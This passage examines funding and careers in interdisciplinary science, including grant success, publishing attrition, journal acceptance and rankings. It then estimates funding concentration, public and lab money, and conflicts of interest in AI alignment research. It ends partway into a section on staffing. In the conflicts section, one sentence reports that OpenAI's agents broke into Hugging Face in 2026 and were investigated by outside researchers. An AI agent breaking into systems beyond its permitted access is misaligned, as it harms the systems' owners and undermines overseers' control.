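HHMI's relevance to hybrid fields is indirect, because its investigators are biomedical scientists who already work at universities and research institutes. Someone like Ruth could use the freedom to combine disciplines, but she would first have to persuade a committee that she was outstanding. Foundation programmes such as Wanner's in behavioral economics are another way to avoid panels, since one officer can back a few people for years, but they depend much more on that officer's judgment.

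### Proposals never written and private money

Grant records include only the proposals that people submit, and Bromham and her co-authors point out that a reputation for bias can discourage interdisciplinary researchers from entering open competitions. Nobody knows how many good ideas are lost this way, or whether their absence makes the measured penalty too high or too low. If the best hybrid researchers have given up on the Council and only weaker ones still apply, panels look more biased than they are. If only the most confident still apply, the penalty for an average hybrid researcher would be larger than the measured 5.8 percentage points.

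Other applicants hide that their work combines fields. Ruth could describe a project on how children learn grammar entirely as linguistics, list a single field and score an interdisciplinary distance of 0. If she won, her grant would appear in the records as a disciplinary success. To measure the effect, the Council would have to ask researchers what they had decided not to propose, or compare their proposals with the papers they later wrote.

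The records also contain little information about private money, which funded much of the early work in cognitive science, behavioral economics and complexity science. Neither the Australian nor the British data include Sloan's grants to universities or the gifts that keep the Santa Fe Institute open. American foundations must list the grants they make in their tax filings, but not the requests they turn down. Outsiders can therefore total a foundation's grants to a field, but cannot calculate a success rate to compare with Australia's.

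## What career and journal records show

Grant records show which proposals were funded, but not whether the applicants were still in research ten years later or whether journals accepted their papers. Researchers have studied these questions using publication lists, faculty rosters and one publisher's submission records.

### Who keeps publishing

Berkes, Marion and colleagues (2024), in *Slow convergence*, followed 154,021 people who earned PhDs in biomedical subjects between 1970 and 2013. They sorted the references in these people's papers into 14 broad disciplines, and scored each paper by the share that fell outside its main discipline, the one it cited most:

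$$I = 1 - \frac{n_{\text{main}}}{n_{\text{all}}}$$

Here *n*ₘₐᵢₙ is the number of references to the main discipline and *n*ₐₗₗ is the total. A paper with 40 references, 24 of them to its main discipline, scores 1 − 24/40 = 0.4, about the average. Each researcher's starting score was the median score of their papers from five years before the PhD to one year after it. Berkes and colleagues treated a career as over after five years without a publication.

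Half of the researchers whose starting interdisciplinarity scores were in the top 1% had stopped publishing within about eight years of the PhD. Among moderately interdisciplinary researchers, who ranked below the top 10% but above the bottom 25%, it took more than 20 years for half to stop. In every group, people who stopped mostly did so early, when they were looking for faculty posts or approaching tenure. Lower grant success may have added to the pressure.

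Other scientists did cite the interdisciplinary papers. When Berkes and colleagues compared papers by the same person, an interdisciplinarity score 0.1 higher cut a paper's chance of being among the least-cited quarter by about 1.2 percentage points. But about two-thirds of this effect came from the difference between papers that cited a single discipline and papers that cited at least a little outside it. The result is therefore better evidence that papers citing only one discipline risk being little cited than that very broad papers do well.

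People who stop publishing have not necessarily failed, since they may have taken good jobs in drug companies, hospitals or government agencies. The publication lists come from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature, so a biologist who moved into engineering and published only in that field would seem to have left research. This error is most likely to affect the most interdisciplinary people.

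Chance may also exaggerate the gap. A researcher with only one early paper gets that paper's score, however unusual, whereas a median over several papers is usually less extreme. The groups at both ends of the scale therefore probably include many people who had published little and were likely to leave anyway, which would help explain why the least interdisciplinary quarter also left sooner than the middle groups. The eight-year figure is based on only about 1,500 people, although the next 9% also left sooner than moderately interdisciplinary researchers.

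Among those who stayed, researchers who started above the median score became less interdisciplinary, especially in their first few years after the PhD, and those who started below it became more so. Each year's newcomers were less interdisciplinary than the people already publishing. Biomedicine has become more interdisciplinary mainly because established scientists who trained in one discipline have broadened their work. They have more security to do so, but they gain slightly fewer citations from it than people who started out interdisciplinary.

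### How many newcomers a field needs

Short careers matter to a hybrid field because it has to replace everyone who leaves. Suppose researchers leave at a constant rate of λ a year. If *h* is the number of years until half of them have left, then:

$$\lambda = \frac{\ln 2}{h} \qquad \text{average career} = \frac{1}{\lambda} = \frac{h}{\ln 2} \approx 1.44\,h$$

Keeping a group at 100 active researchers takes 100λ newcomers a year, where λ is the annual exit rate. The table uses eight years for the most interdisciplinary 1% of researchers and 20 years, the lower limit, for moderately interdisciplinary researchers.

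| | Most interdisciplinary 1% | Moderately interdisciplinary |
|---|---|---|
| Years until half have stopped | 8 | 20 |
| Average career in years | 11.5 | 28.9 |
| Newcomers a year to keep 100 active | 8.7 | 3.5 |
| The same, if everyone stops after 40 years | 8.9 | 4.6 |

At these rates, a field made up of the most interdisciplinary people needs two and a half times as many newcomers to maintain its size as a field of moderately interdisciplinary people. The constant rate is a simplification, because it leaves a quarter of the moderately interdisciplinary group still publishing 40 years after the PhD, when most people have retired. If everyone stops publishing at 40 years, as in the last row, the most interdisciplinary field still needs almost twice as many newcomers.

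In the epidemic model of new fields, shorter stays also slow growth. If authors recruit at the same yearly rate, those who stay 11.5 years bring in 40% as many people as those who stay 28.9 years.

A funder can make up the difference by training more people or helping them stay. If half of the most interdisciplinary group left within ten years instead of eight, the field would need 6.9 newcomers a year for every 100 researchers instead of 8.7. Berkes and colleagues favour support early in the career, partly because people who leave cannot train successors. They found that students of interdisciplinary supervisors did more interdisciplinary work, even excluding papers written with those supervisors, though some students may have chosen them because they already wanted to do such work. The summer camps for behavioral economists reached people at about the same early stage, but economics departments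 also had posts to offer.

### First jobs and pay

Getting a faculty post is a different outcome from continuing to publish. In their study of new US professors, Zheng and colleagues scored each person's doctoral papers with an index much like the one for Australian grant proposals, but based on the disciplines of each paper's references. A paper that splits its references evenly between two disciplines with little in common scores about 0.4.

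A score 0.1 higher reduced the odds of a first post at a top 5% university by between 10.5% (social sciences) and 13.1% (life and earth sciences). A 12% cut in the odds would lower a 10% chance to 8.9%. The effect weakened when Zheng and colleagues widened the group of top universities. Mathematics and computing were the exception overall, but the disadvantage appeared there too among people with PhDs from the highest-ranked universities.

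Hiring committees may prefer people whose work resembles their own. Professors at the highest-ranked universities were themselves less interdisciplinary, and departments whose professors were more interdisciplinary tended to hire newcomers who were too. The correlation between professors' and newcomers' interdisciplinarity was 0.37 in the social sciences and 0.32 in biology and health. This preference could plausibly keep a discipline narrow even if no one on the committee objected to interdisciplinary work.

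The preference may also hold women back, because their average score was 0.45, compared with 0.41 for men. When Zheng and colleagues compared men and women with similar records and equally broad research, women were more likely to get a top post in the life and earth sciences and in biology and health.

Berkes and colleagues cite earlier research that found interdisciplinary graduates had lower starting salaries, were more likely to take postdoctoral posts and had less stable employment. Postdocs usually earn less than professors or company scientists, so the higher share of postdocs may explain some of the pay gap.

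Some universities try to solve the hiring problem with cluster hiring, appointing several people in different departments to work on one theme. Zheng and colleagues list it among the remedies that researchers still need to study. The closest evidence is about how universities are organised. Erin Leahey and Sondra Barringer scored about 160 US research universities on how many research centres and interdisciplinary departments each had in 2012–2013, then counted each university's papers and grants in 2015. The National Academies' workshop proceedings *Measuring Convergence in Science and Engineering* (2021) describes their study.

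Universities with higher scores produced moderately more interdisciplinary papers and won more interdisciplinary grants from the National Institutes of Health. They did not win more interdisciplinary grants from the National Science Foundation, have more highly cited researchers or publish more in *Nature* and *Science*. Universities that already had many interdisciplinary researchers probably built more centres for them, so part of the difference may predate the centres. The study did not measure whether young interdisciplinary researchers found permanent jobs there.

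### Fewer papers, more citations

Leahey, Christine Beckman and Taryn Stanko studied 854 US scientists and found that a score 0.10 higher on the index that Zheng and colleagues used went with 9.6% fewer papers over a career and 6.2% more citations. At that rate, a scientist who would otherwise have written 50 papers writes about 45. On a common scale, the loss of papers was larger than the gain in citations.

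The penalty came only from combining distant disciplines in a single paper. Scientists who drew on many subjects published more, unless the subjects were far apart. Those who wrote separate papers in several disciplines faced no penalty. This supports the habit Dan Sperber described of writing up each result separately for each discipline.

Collaborators who had worked together before faced a smaller penalty, probably because they had learned to understand one another. A humanities scholar Leahey interviewed said, "It looks like I went into a coma or something," describing the publication gap left by learning a second discipline.

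Leahey found that interdisciplinary scientists have both more highly cited papers and more flops, which appears to contradict Berkes and colleagues' finding that interdisciplinary papers are less likely to be flops. But Leahey measured how widely citations vary across each scientist's papers. Citations vary much more across three papers with 8, 12 and 100 citations than across three with 5, 10 and 15, even though the least-cited paper in the first set has more citations than the least-cited in the second. A few highly cited papers could therefore produce much of her result.

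The disagreement about output is harder to resolve. Zheng and colleagues found that new professors with broader doctoral research published more over the ten years after the PhD. In biology and health, a breadth score 0.1 higher was associated with 0.74 more papers by the tenth year at the top 10% of universities and 0.28 more elsewhere. If top universities demand more of interdisciplinary candidates, those they hire will be unusually productive.

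The two studies also measured breadth at different times. Leahey's scores cover whole careers, and individual scientists published less in the years when their own work was more interdisciplinary. Zheng and colleagues measured breadth only in the years around the PhD. Berkes and colleagues found that people who start out broad usually narrow their work soon afterwards, so Zheng's professors may have gained useful skills as students and then written papers that were easier to finish. A study that followed the same people from the PhD onwards, including those who left, could test this.

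Leahey found little sign that journals were responsible for the lower output. Across 711 articles in two journals, the more interdisciplinary ones did not take longer to review. Among working papers that the scientists she studied had posted online, those that later appeared in journals were no less interdisciplinary than the rest. But she could time reviews only for accepted articles, so her average leaves out papers that referees rejected quickly.

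### What journals accept

*Evaluating interdisciplinary research*, by Sidney Xiang, Daniel Romero and Misha Teplitskiy, analyses 128,950 manuscripts, both accepted and rejected, that scientists submitted to 62 journals between 2018 and 2022. The records came from the journals' British publisher, the Institute of Physics Publishing.

They applied the same kind of index to a manuscript's topic and to its knowledge base. The topic is the mix of disciplines in the title and abstract, and the knowledge base is the mix of disciplines in the works the manuscript cites. A paper on how heatwaves affect hospital admissions has an interdisciplinary topic even if it cites only climate scientists. A paper on magnets that uses methods from ecology and computer science has a narrow topic but an interdisciplinary knowledge base.

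Manuscripts whose knowledge base was one standard deviation broader were 0.9 percentage points more likely to be accepted, and each of their reviews was 0.7 points more likely to be favourable. Manuscripts whose topic was one standard deviation broader were 1.2 points less likely to be accepted, and each of their reviews was 0.4 points less likely to be favourable.

Manuscripts with broad topics often have broad references too, so Xiang and her co-authors also fitted a model that includes both:

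$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = a - 0.096\,T + 0.102\,K + 0.042\,TK$$

Here *P* is the chance of acceptance, *T* and *K* are the breadth of topic and knowledge base in standard deviations from the average, and *a* covers everything else, such as the journal and the authors' experience. If an average manuscript has a 50% chance, then *a* is 0 and the model gives these results:

| Topic | Knowledge base | Chance of acceptance |
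|---|---|---|
| Average | Average | 50.0% |
| Broad (+1) | Narrow (−1) | 44.0% |
| Broad (+1) | Average | 47.6% |
| Broad (+1) | Broad (+1) | 51.2% |
| Narrow (−1) | Broad (+1) | 53.9% |

Broad references offset a broad topic but do not make it an advantage. Ruth's best chance with a physics-style journal would be to ask a question its readers recognise as their own and answer it with whatever the other disciplines offer. The differences are also small, at most about ten points in the table, and few manuscripts combine a broad topic with narrow references or the reverse.

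The kind of journal made more difference than these averages suggest. Xiang and her co-authors compared journals that the publisher lists as interdisciplinary, or under several subjects, with single-subject journals. The interdisciplinary group favoured both kinds of breadth. Referees for the single-subject journals liked manuscripts with broad references, but the journals were slightly less likely to accept them. The overall advantage of a broad knowledge base therefore depends on journals that favour such work.

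These results do not establish that adding references gets a paper accepted. Authors who read widely may also do better research, and the only control for quality was the authors' previous publications and citations. The sample also leaves out many rejected manuscripts, because a manuscript could be scored only if a public index had a record of it, and a rejected manuscript usually has one only if it appeared elsewhere or online. Rejected manuscripts made up 60.5% of all submissions but 45.1% of the sample. If journals rejected many interdisciplinary manuscripts that never appeared anywhere, the true penalty is larger. The results come from the physical sciences, where few papers combine disciplines as distant as physics and sociology.

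Authors describe a more serious problem than these figures show. *Not real or too soft?* (2025) reports on researchers who publish interdisciplinary work in software engineering, the study of how people build and maintain programs. They said that journals and conferences often judged their work irrelevant or out of scope, and that some reviewers lacked the expertise to assess it. They advised writing papers with a narrow focus, stressing the benefit to software engineering, and making the team member from the journal's own field the lead author. A few suggested becoming an established researcher first.

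These are complaints about rejections, which most researchers have. But the advice to narrow the topic fits the physics results, and the advice to wait fits Sperber's joke about getting a job first. Young researchers who follow this advice will publish more easily, but their papers will look like work in an older discipline.

### Which journals count

A journal that welcomes hybrid work helps an author less if employers rank it low. In *How journal rankings can suppress interdisciplinary research*, Ismael Rafols and colleagues compared three innovation-studies units with three business schools on the Association of Business Schools' list, which sorts journals into five grades from 1 to 4\*. The lowest grade scored 0.78 on the diversity index and the highest scored 0.57. Most of the 21 top-grade journals they could classify were in management, business and finance.

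| Unit | Average journal grade (4\* counts as 5) | Papers in listed journals | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edinburgh (innovation studies) | 2.82 | 43% | 2.69 |
| Sussex (innovation studies) | 2.65 | 51% | 5.11 |
| Manchester (innovation studies) | 2.54 | 74% | 3.50 |
| Imperial (business school) | 3.36 | 69% | 5.30 |
| Warwick (business school) | 3.01 | 79% | 2.91 |
| London (business school) | 3.92 | 93% | 5.04 |

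Every business school scored higher on the journal list than every innovation unit, but the order by citations was different. Sussex's innovation unit received about as many citations per paper as the Imperial and London business schools, and Manchester's received more than Warwick's business school. When Rafols and colleagues gave less weight to citations from papers with long reference lists, Edinburgh's innovation unit came first.

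The list could affect funding as well as reputation. British universities receive research funding based on a national assessment, and the formula gave nothing for papers judged grade 1, one unit for grade 2, three for grade 3 and nine for grade 4. London's average grade was about one and a half times Manchester's, but Rafols and colleagues estimated that London would get about 2.2 times as much money if assessors followed the list.

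Researchers also had to submit four papers each. Since only 43% of Edinburgh's papers were in listed journals, an average researcher there would need to write about nine papers to have four that counted, compared with just over four in London. Writing for business journals would be easier. Rafols and colleagues cite research finding that British economics departments had already narrowed their hiring in favour of mainstream economists.

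The evidence is suggestive but covers only six units, and four of the five authors worked at the Sussex unit. The top grade contains fewer journals than the middle ones, which makes it look less diverse. The assessment did not officially use the list, but earlier studies had found that journal grades were by far the best predictor of its 2008 results.

The data from physics journals suggest a smaller problem than Rafols and colleagues describe, but the two studies cover different stages of publication. Interdisciplinary manuscripts may be accepted almost as often as others and still harm an author's career if the journals that publish them count for less.

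### Recognition that comes late

Interdisciplinary papers tend to reach their citation peak late, and novel papers seem to as well. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, studied papers whose reference lists combined journals that no earlier paper had combined. These new combinations often cross disciplines, but they can also occur within one.

Novel papers were more likely than others to be among the most-cited 1% of papers from their field and year. In a summary for the website Social Science Space, Wang and his co-authors wrote that highly novel papers had a 40% higher chance, which would raise a 1% chance to about 1.4%. But according to their article for the economics website VoxEU, novel papers were less likely to be top-cited in counts covering under five years, and had a clear advantage only in counts covering at least nine. Novel papers also appeared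 in journals with lower impact factors (average citations per article) than one would expect.

Teplitskiy has separately found that journals give novel manuscripts better evaluations. This is compatible with the last result, because Teplitskiy examined how journals treated the manuscripts they received, while Wang and his co-authors looked at where papers ended up. Researchers may not submit unusual papers to the most prestigious journals, just as some interdisciplinary researchers may not apply for open grants.

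In *Benefits and detriments of interdisciplinarity on early career scientists’ performance*, Unger, Erhard and colleagues (2022) are more encouraging about early-career risks. They found that US physicists and psychologists who focused on new combinations of existing knowledge early in their careers had more impact later, and they call moderate departures from the mainstream a rewarding strategy. This need not conflict with the biomedical evidence, because an approach can benefit those who stay while driving others out.

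Novel papers needed nine years to show a clear advantage, and this delay makes it harder for interdisciplinary researchers to stay in research. Half of the most interdisciplinary biomedical researchers had stopped publishing within about eight years of the PhD.

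## Who pays for AI alignment research

Much of the money for alignment research comes from a few private funders who can decide within weeks, so alignment researchers often don't have to wait for journals and tenure committees to recognise their work, as the scientists in those studies did. The largest funder, Coefficient Giving, supplied roughly 70% of the field's publicly traceable philanthropic money in 2025.

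### From small gifts to large grants

Before 2015, the few people working on alignment relied mostly on small gifts from individuals. That year Open Philanthropy, which took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025, began making grants in AI safety. It had started as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger recalls that the early grants felt highly speculative and that there were too few people to fund. Some of the grants were small, such as $250,000 in 2019 for a student summer programme that now trains about a hundred people at a time. Other donors joined, including Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped to build Skype, but Open Philanthropy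 remained the main funder.

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million. By September it expected to pass $1 billion for the year, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

These are promises, and some cover several years. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling untrustworthy AI systems, is to get more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, is to get $68 million over three. *Funders*, Epoch AI's list of its larger donations, shows $22.7 million from Coefficient in October 2026. That is almost exactly a third of the $68 million, so the money seems to arrive a year at a time. Spending on research is therefore probably growing more slowly than the totals suggest.

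Coefficient says it is in a hurry mainly because it thinks AI powerful enough to transform society may arrive within a few years and because it expects a wave of new donors. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so money now is worth more to them than money in two years. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it.

Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation that wants to use AI systems to speed up theoretical and experimental alignment research. Geoffrey Irving, previously chief scientist of the UK government's AI Security Institute, leads it. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the first $108 million is a base grant, part of which Resolution will pass on to other researchers, and the remaining $52 million depends on how well hiring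 goes and how much computing the work needs. Coefficient is the only initial funder, and the grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. The grant is almost as large as everything Coefficient committed in these areas in 2024, and about twenty times what Russell Sage spent on behavioral economics in 25 years, without adjusting for inflation.

Coefficient moved faster still for Jacob Tsimerman, a winner of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. It approved an initial $10 million 12 days after first talking to him, for an institute he is setting up to encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. This is closer to how the Howard Hughes Medical Institute chooses people than to how a research council judges projects, though Howard Hughes backs scientists for work in a subject they already know. A Fields Medal is good evidence of mathematical ability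 but much weaker evidence that other mathematicians will follow the winner into a new subject, and Coefficient had little time to ask them in 12 days.

### How concentrated is the money?

Funding concentration is the share of a field's money that comes from its largest funder or funders. The best public figures for alignment come from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which is updated by Manifund, a platform for funding projects in public. The table gives the bulletin's estimates as of 1 November 2026, in millions of dollars.

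| Funder | Gave in 2025 | Expected to give in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | not listed | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
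| Four smaller funders | 7.2 | 33 |
| Total | 566.2 | 1,852 |

Coefficient's share is 409/566.2, or 72%, in 2025 and 1,000/1,852, or 54%, in 2026. Economists often use a second measure, which takes account of how the rest of the money is spread:

$$N = \frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

Here *sᵢ* is each funder's share of the total and *N* is the effective number of funders. *N* would be 5 if five funders gave equal amounts and 1 if one funder gave everything. For alignment, *N* rises from 1.8 in 2025 to 3.0 in 2026. By either measure the field is becoming less dependent on one funder, even though that funder has more than doubled its giving.

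Manifund's 2025 figure for Coefficient differs from Coefficient's own total of $351 million because the two cover different grants. Manifund added up two public lists, $324.3 million from a fund for AI and $85.0 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks generally, some of which presumably has little to do with AI. Coefficient's total covers technical AI safety, security and field-building. The public lists also omit some grants, such as the Resolution grant, which was announced in July 2026 and still missing in November. Coefficient also sometimes changes the dates or categories of its grants, which lowered the 2025 total for the second fund from $97.0 million to $85.0 million in a few weeks.

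Some money also appears in the table twice, or under a name other than its donor's. Coefficient gave $25.6 million to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes its own grants and is one of the four smaller funders. Moskovitz is personally paying $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round and about $5 million of Lightcone Commons' first. That $34 million comes from the same fortune as Coefficient's money, but different people advise on where it goes, so whether to count the two together depends on the question being asked.

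| Assumption | Coefficient's share |
|---|---|
| 2025, as listed | 72% |
| 2025, using Coefficient's own total of $351 million | 69% |
| 2026, as listed | 54% |
| 2026, adding Moskovitz's $34 million | 56% |
| 2026, without the OpenAI Foundation | 62% |
| 2026, if the OpenAI Foundation, Longview and Macroscopic each give half as much as listed | 63% |

The corrections for double counting hardly matter, but the forecasts for the other funders matter more because they are uncertain. Longview, which mainly advises rich donors, has taken down the hiring page that gave its $200 million target, and Macroscopic's $100 million is an upper limit that also covers other causes. The actual fall may therefore be smaller than the forecast fall from 72% to 54%.

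A few organisations may also continue to guide funding decisions even if the money comes from more donors. Coefficient Giving says its grantmaking is now limited mainly by staff time. New donors will need advice, and the organisations best able to give it are those already in the table. Both Coefficient and Longview are recruiting new donors.

### Public and academic money

The largest public programme in these sources is the Alignment Project, which the UK's AI Security Institute launched in July 2025 with over £15 million. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the fund at £27 million, about $36 million. More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a board then chose 60, about one in thirteen of all applications, which is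 a lower success rate than even the most interdisciplinary proposals had in Australia.

The project recruits from other disciplines, including mathematics, economics and cognitive science. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, for example, study how to design rules that lead self-interested people to behave well. They will apply the same tools to AI systems while remaining professors of economics. Like many of Warren Weaver's grants in biology, the project pays established scholars to bring their methods to a new problem.

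Public money covers only part of the fund. OpenAI supplies £5.6 million, about 21% of the total, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business also back it. The institute has also lost staff to better-funded work. The founders Resolution lists include Irving and two members of the alignment team that ran the project. Berger, whose foundation paid for Resolution, told Semafor that government AI safety institutes have struggled to keep their people (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*).

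In the United States, Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, concentrates on academic research. It gave about $10 million to 27 AI safety projects in 2025, an average of $370,000 each. Three of its calls for proposals closed in 2026, but by November it had announced no winners from any of them. One of these, a joint call with Google DeepMind and others, offered up to $10 million in total for work on the safety of systems made of many AI agents.

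AI Forge, a joint programme of the US defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation, funds university-led research on understanding and controlling AI systems. Its awards are about $1.5 million for one year, which covers a good deal of computing and staff time. But PhD students need support for several years, so a professor who takes on students with this money has to find more almost immediately.

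Universities have noticed the money available from private funders. In March 2026, Ohio State's head of foundation relations walked faculty through opportunities at two of them, Schmidt Sciences and Coefficient, according to *Event Recap* (2026) from the university's TDAI. The seminar covered research grants. A department that wants to make alignment a permanent part of its teaching still has to find its own funding for a faculty position.

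### What the companies spend

Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, employ many alignment researchers. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says the company invests "heavily" in such work but gives no figure. Lab spending is the largest unknown in any estimate of who pays for alignment. If the labs together spend more than $1.9 billion a year on it, they outspend all the funders in the table combined.

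The sums AI companies give to outside researchers are easier to find than their in-house spending, and smaller. OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project is £5.6 million (about $7.5 million). The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, set up a fund of just over $10 million in October 2023. It had given most of the money away by the end of 2025 and now appears to be winding the fund down. The chipmaker Nvidia promised UK researchers computing worth $250 million over five years, which they can't use to pay salaries. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026) describes similar grants, fellowships and residencies at Google, Microsoft and Meta, though much of that work is on AI in general.

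OpenAI argues that labs should do the research that needs their models and computing power, while independent researchers explore ideas that don't fit any company's plans. This division is sensible, but it lets the company decide which work needs its models.

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, could become a much larger source. It expects to invest $25 billion over the coming years in curing diseases and in what it calls AI resilience. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, runs the resilience programme. His *Resilience in the age of AI* lists AI model safety as one of the programme's four initial areas, alongside biological threats, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people. In June 2026 the programme was finalising more than $130 million in grants, but by November it had published no list of recipients, and it has no way for alignment researchers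 to apply. Only part of the $250 million in Manifund's table is therefore likely to reach alignment. The foundation's first grants, according to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund* (2026), were $40.5 million for 208 community organisations.

### The Anthropic windfall

Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time in November 2026, at a price that valued it at about $1.5 trillion. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, separates the charitable money that may follow into three streams:

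- The company has put 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion on 23 November, into a fund of its own. It has not announced when the fund will start giving.
- Employees have pledged shares worth about $23 billion, which the company will match with roughly $53 billion more. Both figures assume a share price of $95. About half the staff take part.
- The seven founders have said they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price. The pledges are not legally binding.

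Little of this can be donated before spring 2027, because many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until then. Founders may have to wait until late that year. Donors can also put shares in accounts that never have to pay out.

Nobody knows how much will go to alignment, since Anthropic's employees also care about causes such as global health and animal welfare. At the price on 23 November, the employees' shares and the company's match were worth about $70 billion. If 5% of that went to alignment over ten years, the field would receive roughly $350 million a year, about what Coefficient committed in 2025. The estimate is proportional to the share price, which fell by about 10% between the first day's close and 23 November.

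### Conflicts of interest

Much of this new money would come from people whose wealth depends on a company that alignment researchers are supposed to examine. *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, an article on the technology news site TNW, argues that if AI shares collapse, the budget for checking AI companies will shrink just when the case for checking them grows stronger. This is only partly true now, because the largest funder's money came mainly from Facebook. It would become more accurate if Anthropic's staff became the main donors and kept their shares.

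Redwood Research is the case TNW had in mind. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI brought in outsiders to investigate. Redwood's chief scientist spent six days at the company with two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Redwood depends on philanthropy, including $36.6 million that Coefficient gave it in November 2025, so it was financially independent of OpenAI. But Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reports that he and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. They have not disclosed which nonprofit, so outsiders can't tell what a rise in Anthropic's shares will pay for.

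Personal ties are a separate worry. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) examines twelve organisations that jointly called on AI companies to use "meaningfully independent" evaluators. He argues that all but a few belong to a network that grew with funding from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good. He also argues that they share people with one another, with funders and with AI companies. The head of one had worked at OpenAI and at Longview.

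Funders' staff have made similar moves. Joe Carlsmith, a long-serving researcher at Open Philanthropy, left to work on the character of Anthropic's AI model (Carlsmith 2025, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*). The head of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme went to the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026. Such overlaps are normal in small fields, and Eric Wanner continued to support behavioral economics when he moved from one foundation to another. But Wanner's foundations had no stake in whether economists' theories were right. Bak-Coleman's evidence of close ties is a reason to check evaluators' findings, but it doesn't prove that any of them are wrong.

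Money can also bias which questions people ask, without anyone acting dishonestly. An employee who believes Anthropic is making AI safer will naturally favor research the company can use over a campaign to slow it down. Tallinn's priorities include speed limits on AI, liability laws and off-switches, so continued giving by him and donors like him matters to advocates of these measures. The expected windfall has not silenced critics. The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, signed a statement attacking the company's reputation for safety (Center for AI Safety, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company*, 2026).

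Funders have safeguards against conflicts of interest. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires grantmakers to list family, partners, close friends, former employers and financial interests that might affect their decisions. The legal team can then bring in an independent reviewer or remove the grantmaker from the decision. Staff may not trade shares in companies on a restricted list. When Coefficient invests in AI or biosecurity companies, it now gives the shares to a charity that buys mosquito nets, so its advice on AI policy can't raise the value of its own holdings (Against Malaria Foundation, *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments*, 2026). OpenAI says its gift to the Alignment Project has no influence on which projects win funding.

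Rules like these deal with a grantmaker's friendships and shareholdings, but they do little about a grantee that knows its next grant must come from the same funder as the last. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, announced commitments of over $30 million from what it called a diverse group of funders. A copy of Coefficient's grant list, Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* (2026), records $28.7 million from Coefficient in September 2025. If the copy is accurate and the announcement includes that grant, one funder supplied most of the money.

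Funders can also react to what researchers say in public. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a grant recommendation because it objected to the recipient's public statements. A funder is entitled to do that, but it harms a researcher much more in a field with three effective funders than in one with thirty.

The Astralis Foundation has the strictest rule on donations of any funder in Manifund's table, refusing money from major AI companies and their employees. It pools gifts from more than a dozen donors, none of them dominant. The $100 million it plans for 2026 is about 5% of the listed total.

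## Where alignment researchers work and publish

Alignment organisations can now raise money faster than they can find people to hire. By the best public estimate, about 400 full-time-equivalent staff worked on AI safety in 2022, 300 on technical research and 100 on policy, governance and advocacy. By 2025 the total was about 1,100, including 600 in technical work.

### Counting the people

These figures come from a list of organisations that work on safety. Its compiler searched for them with help from an AI research tool, then looked at each group's website and estimated how many of its staff did such work. The 2025 list has 70 technical organisations, a few of which had closed, and 45 others. The number of technical staff grew by about 21% a year from 2010 to 2025. At that rate it would reach about 750 in 2026, but nobody seems to have repeated the count.

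The method misses people who work on safety anywhere that doesn't call itself a safety organisation, and it probably undercounts universities most. Only about 130 of the 620 active technical staff it counts are at universities, in 16 groups, 13 of which are named after a single professor. A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI objected that the list gave his centre 10 people when it had about 18, and left out many Chinese groups. The numbers for frontier labs also look low, with 40 technical staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI.

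Some errors inflate the total. The list counts 25 people at a Cambridge centre, although one of the centre's members thinks only about a quarter of its work concerns the risks of advanced AI. It also includes Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. The omissions probably leave out more people than these errors add, so the true total is likely higher than 1,100.

### Getting in

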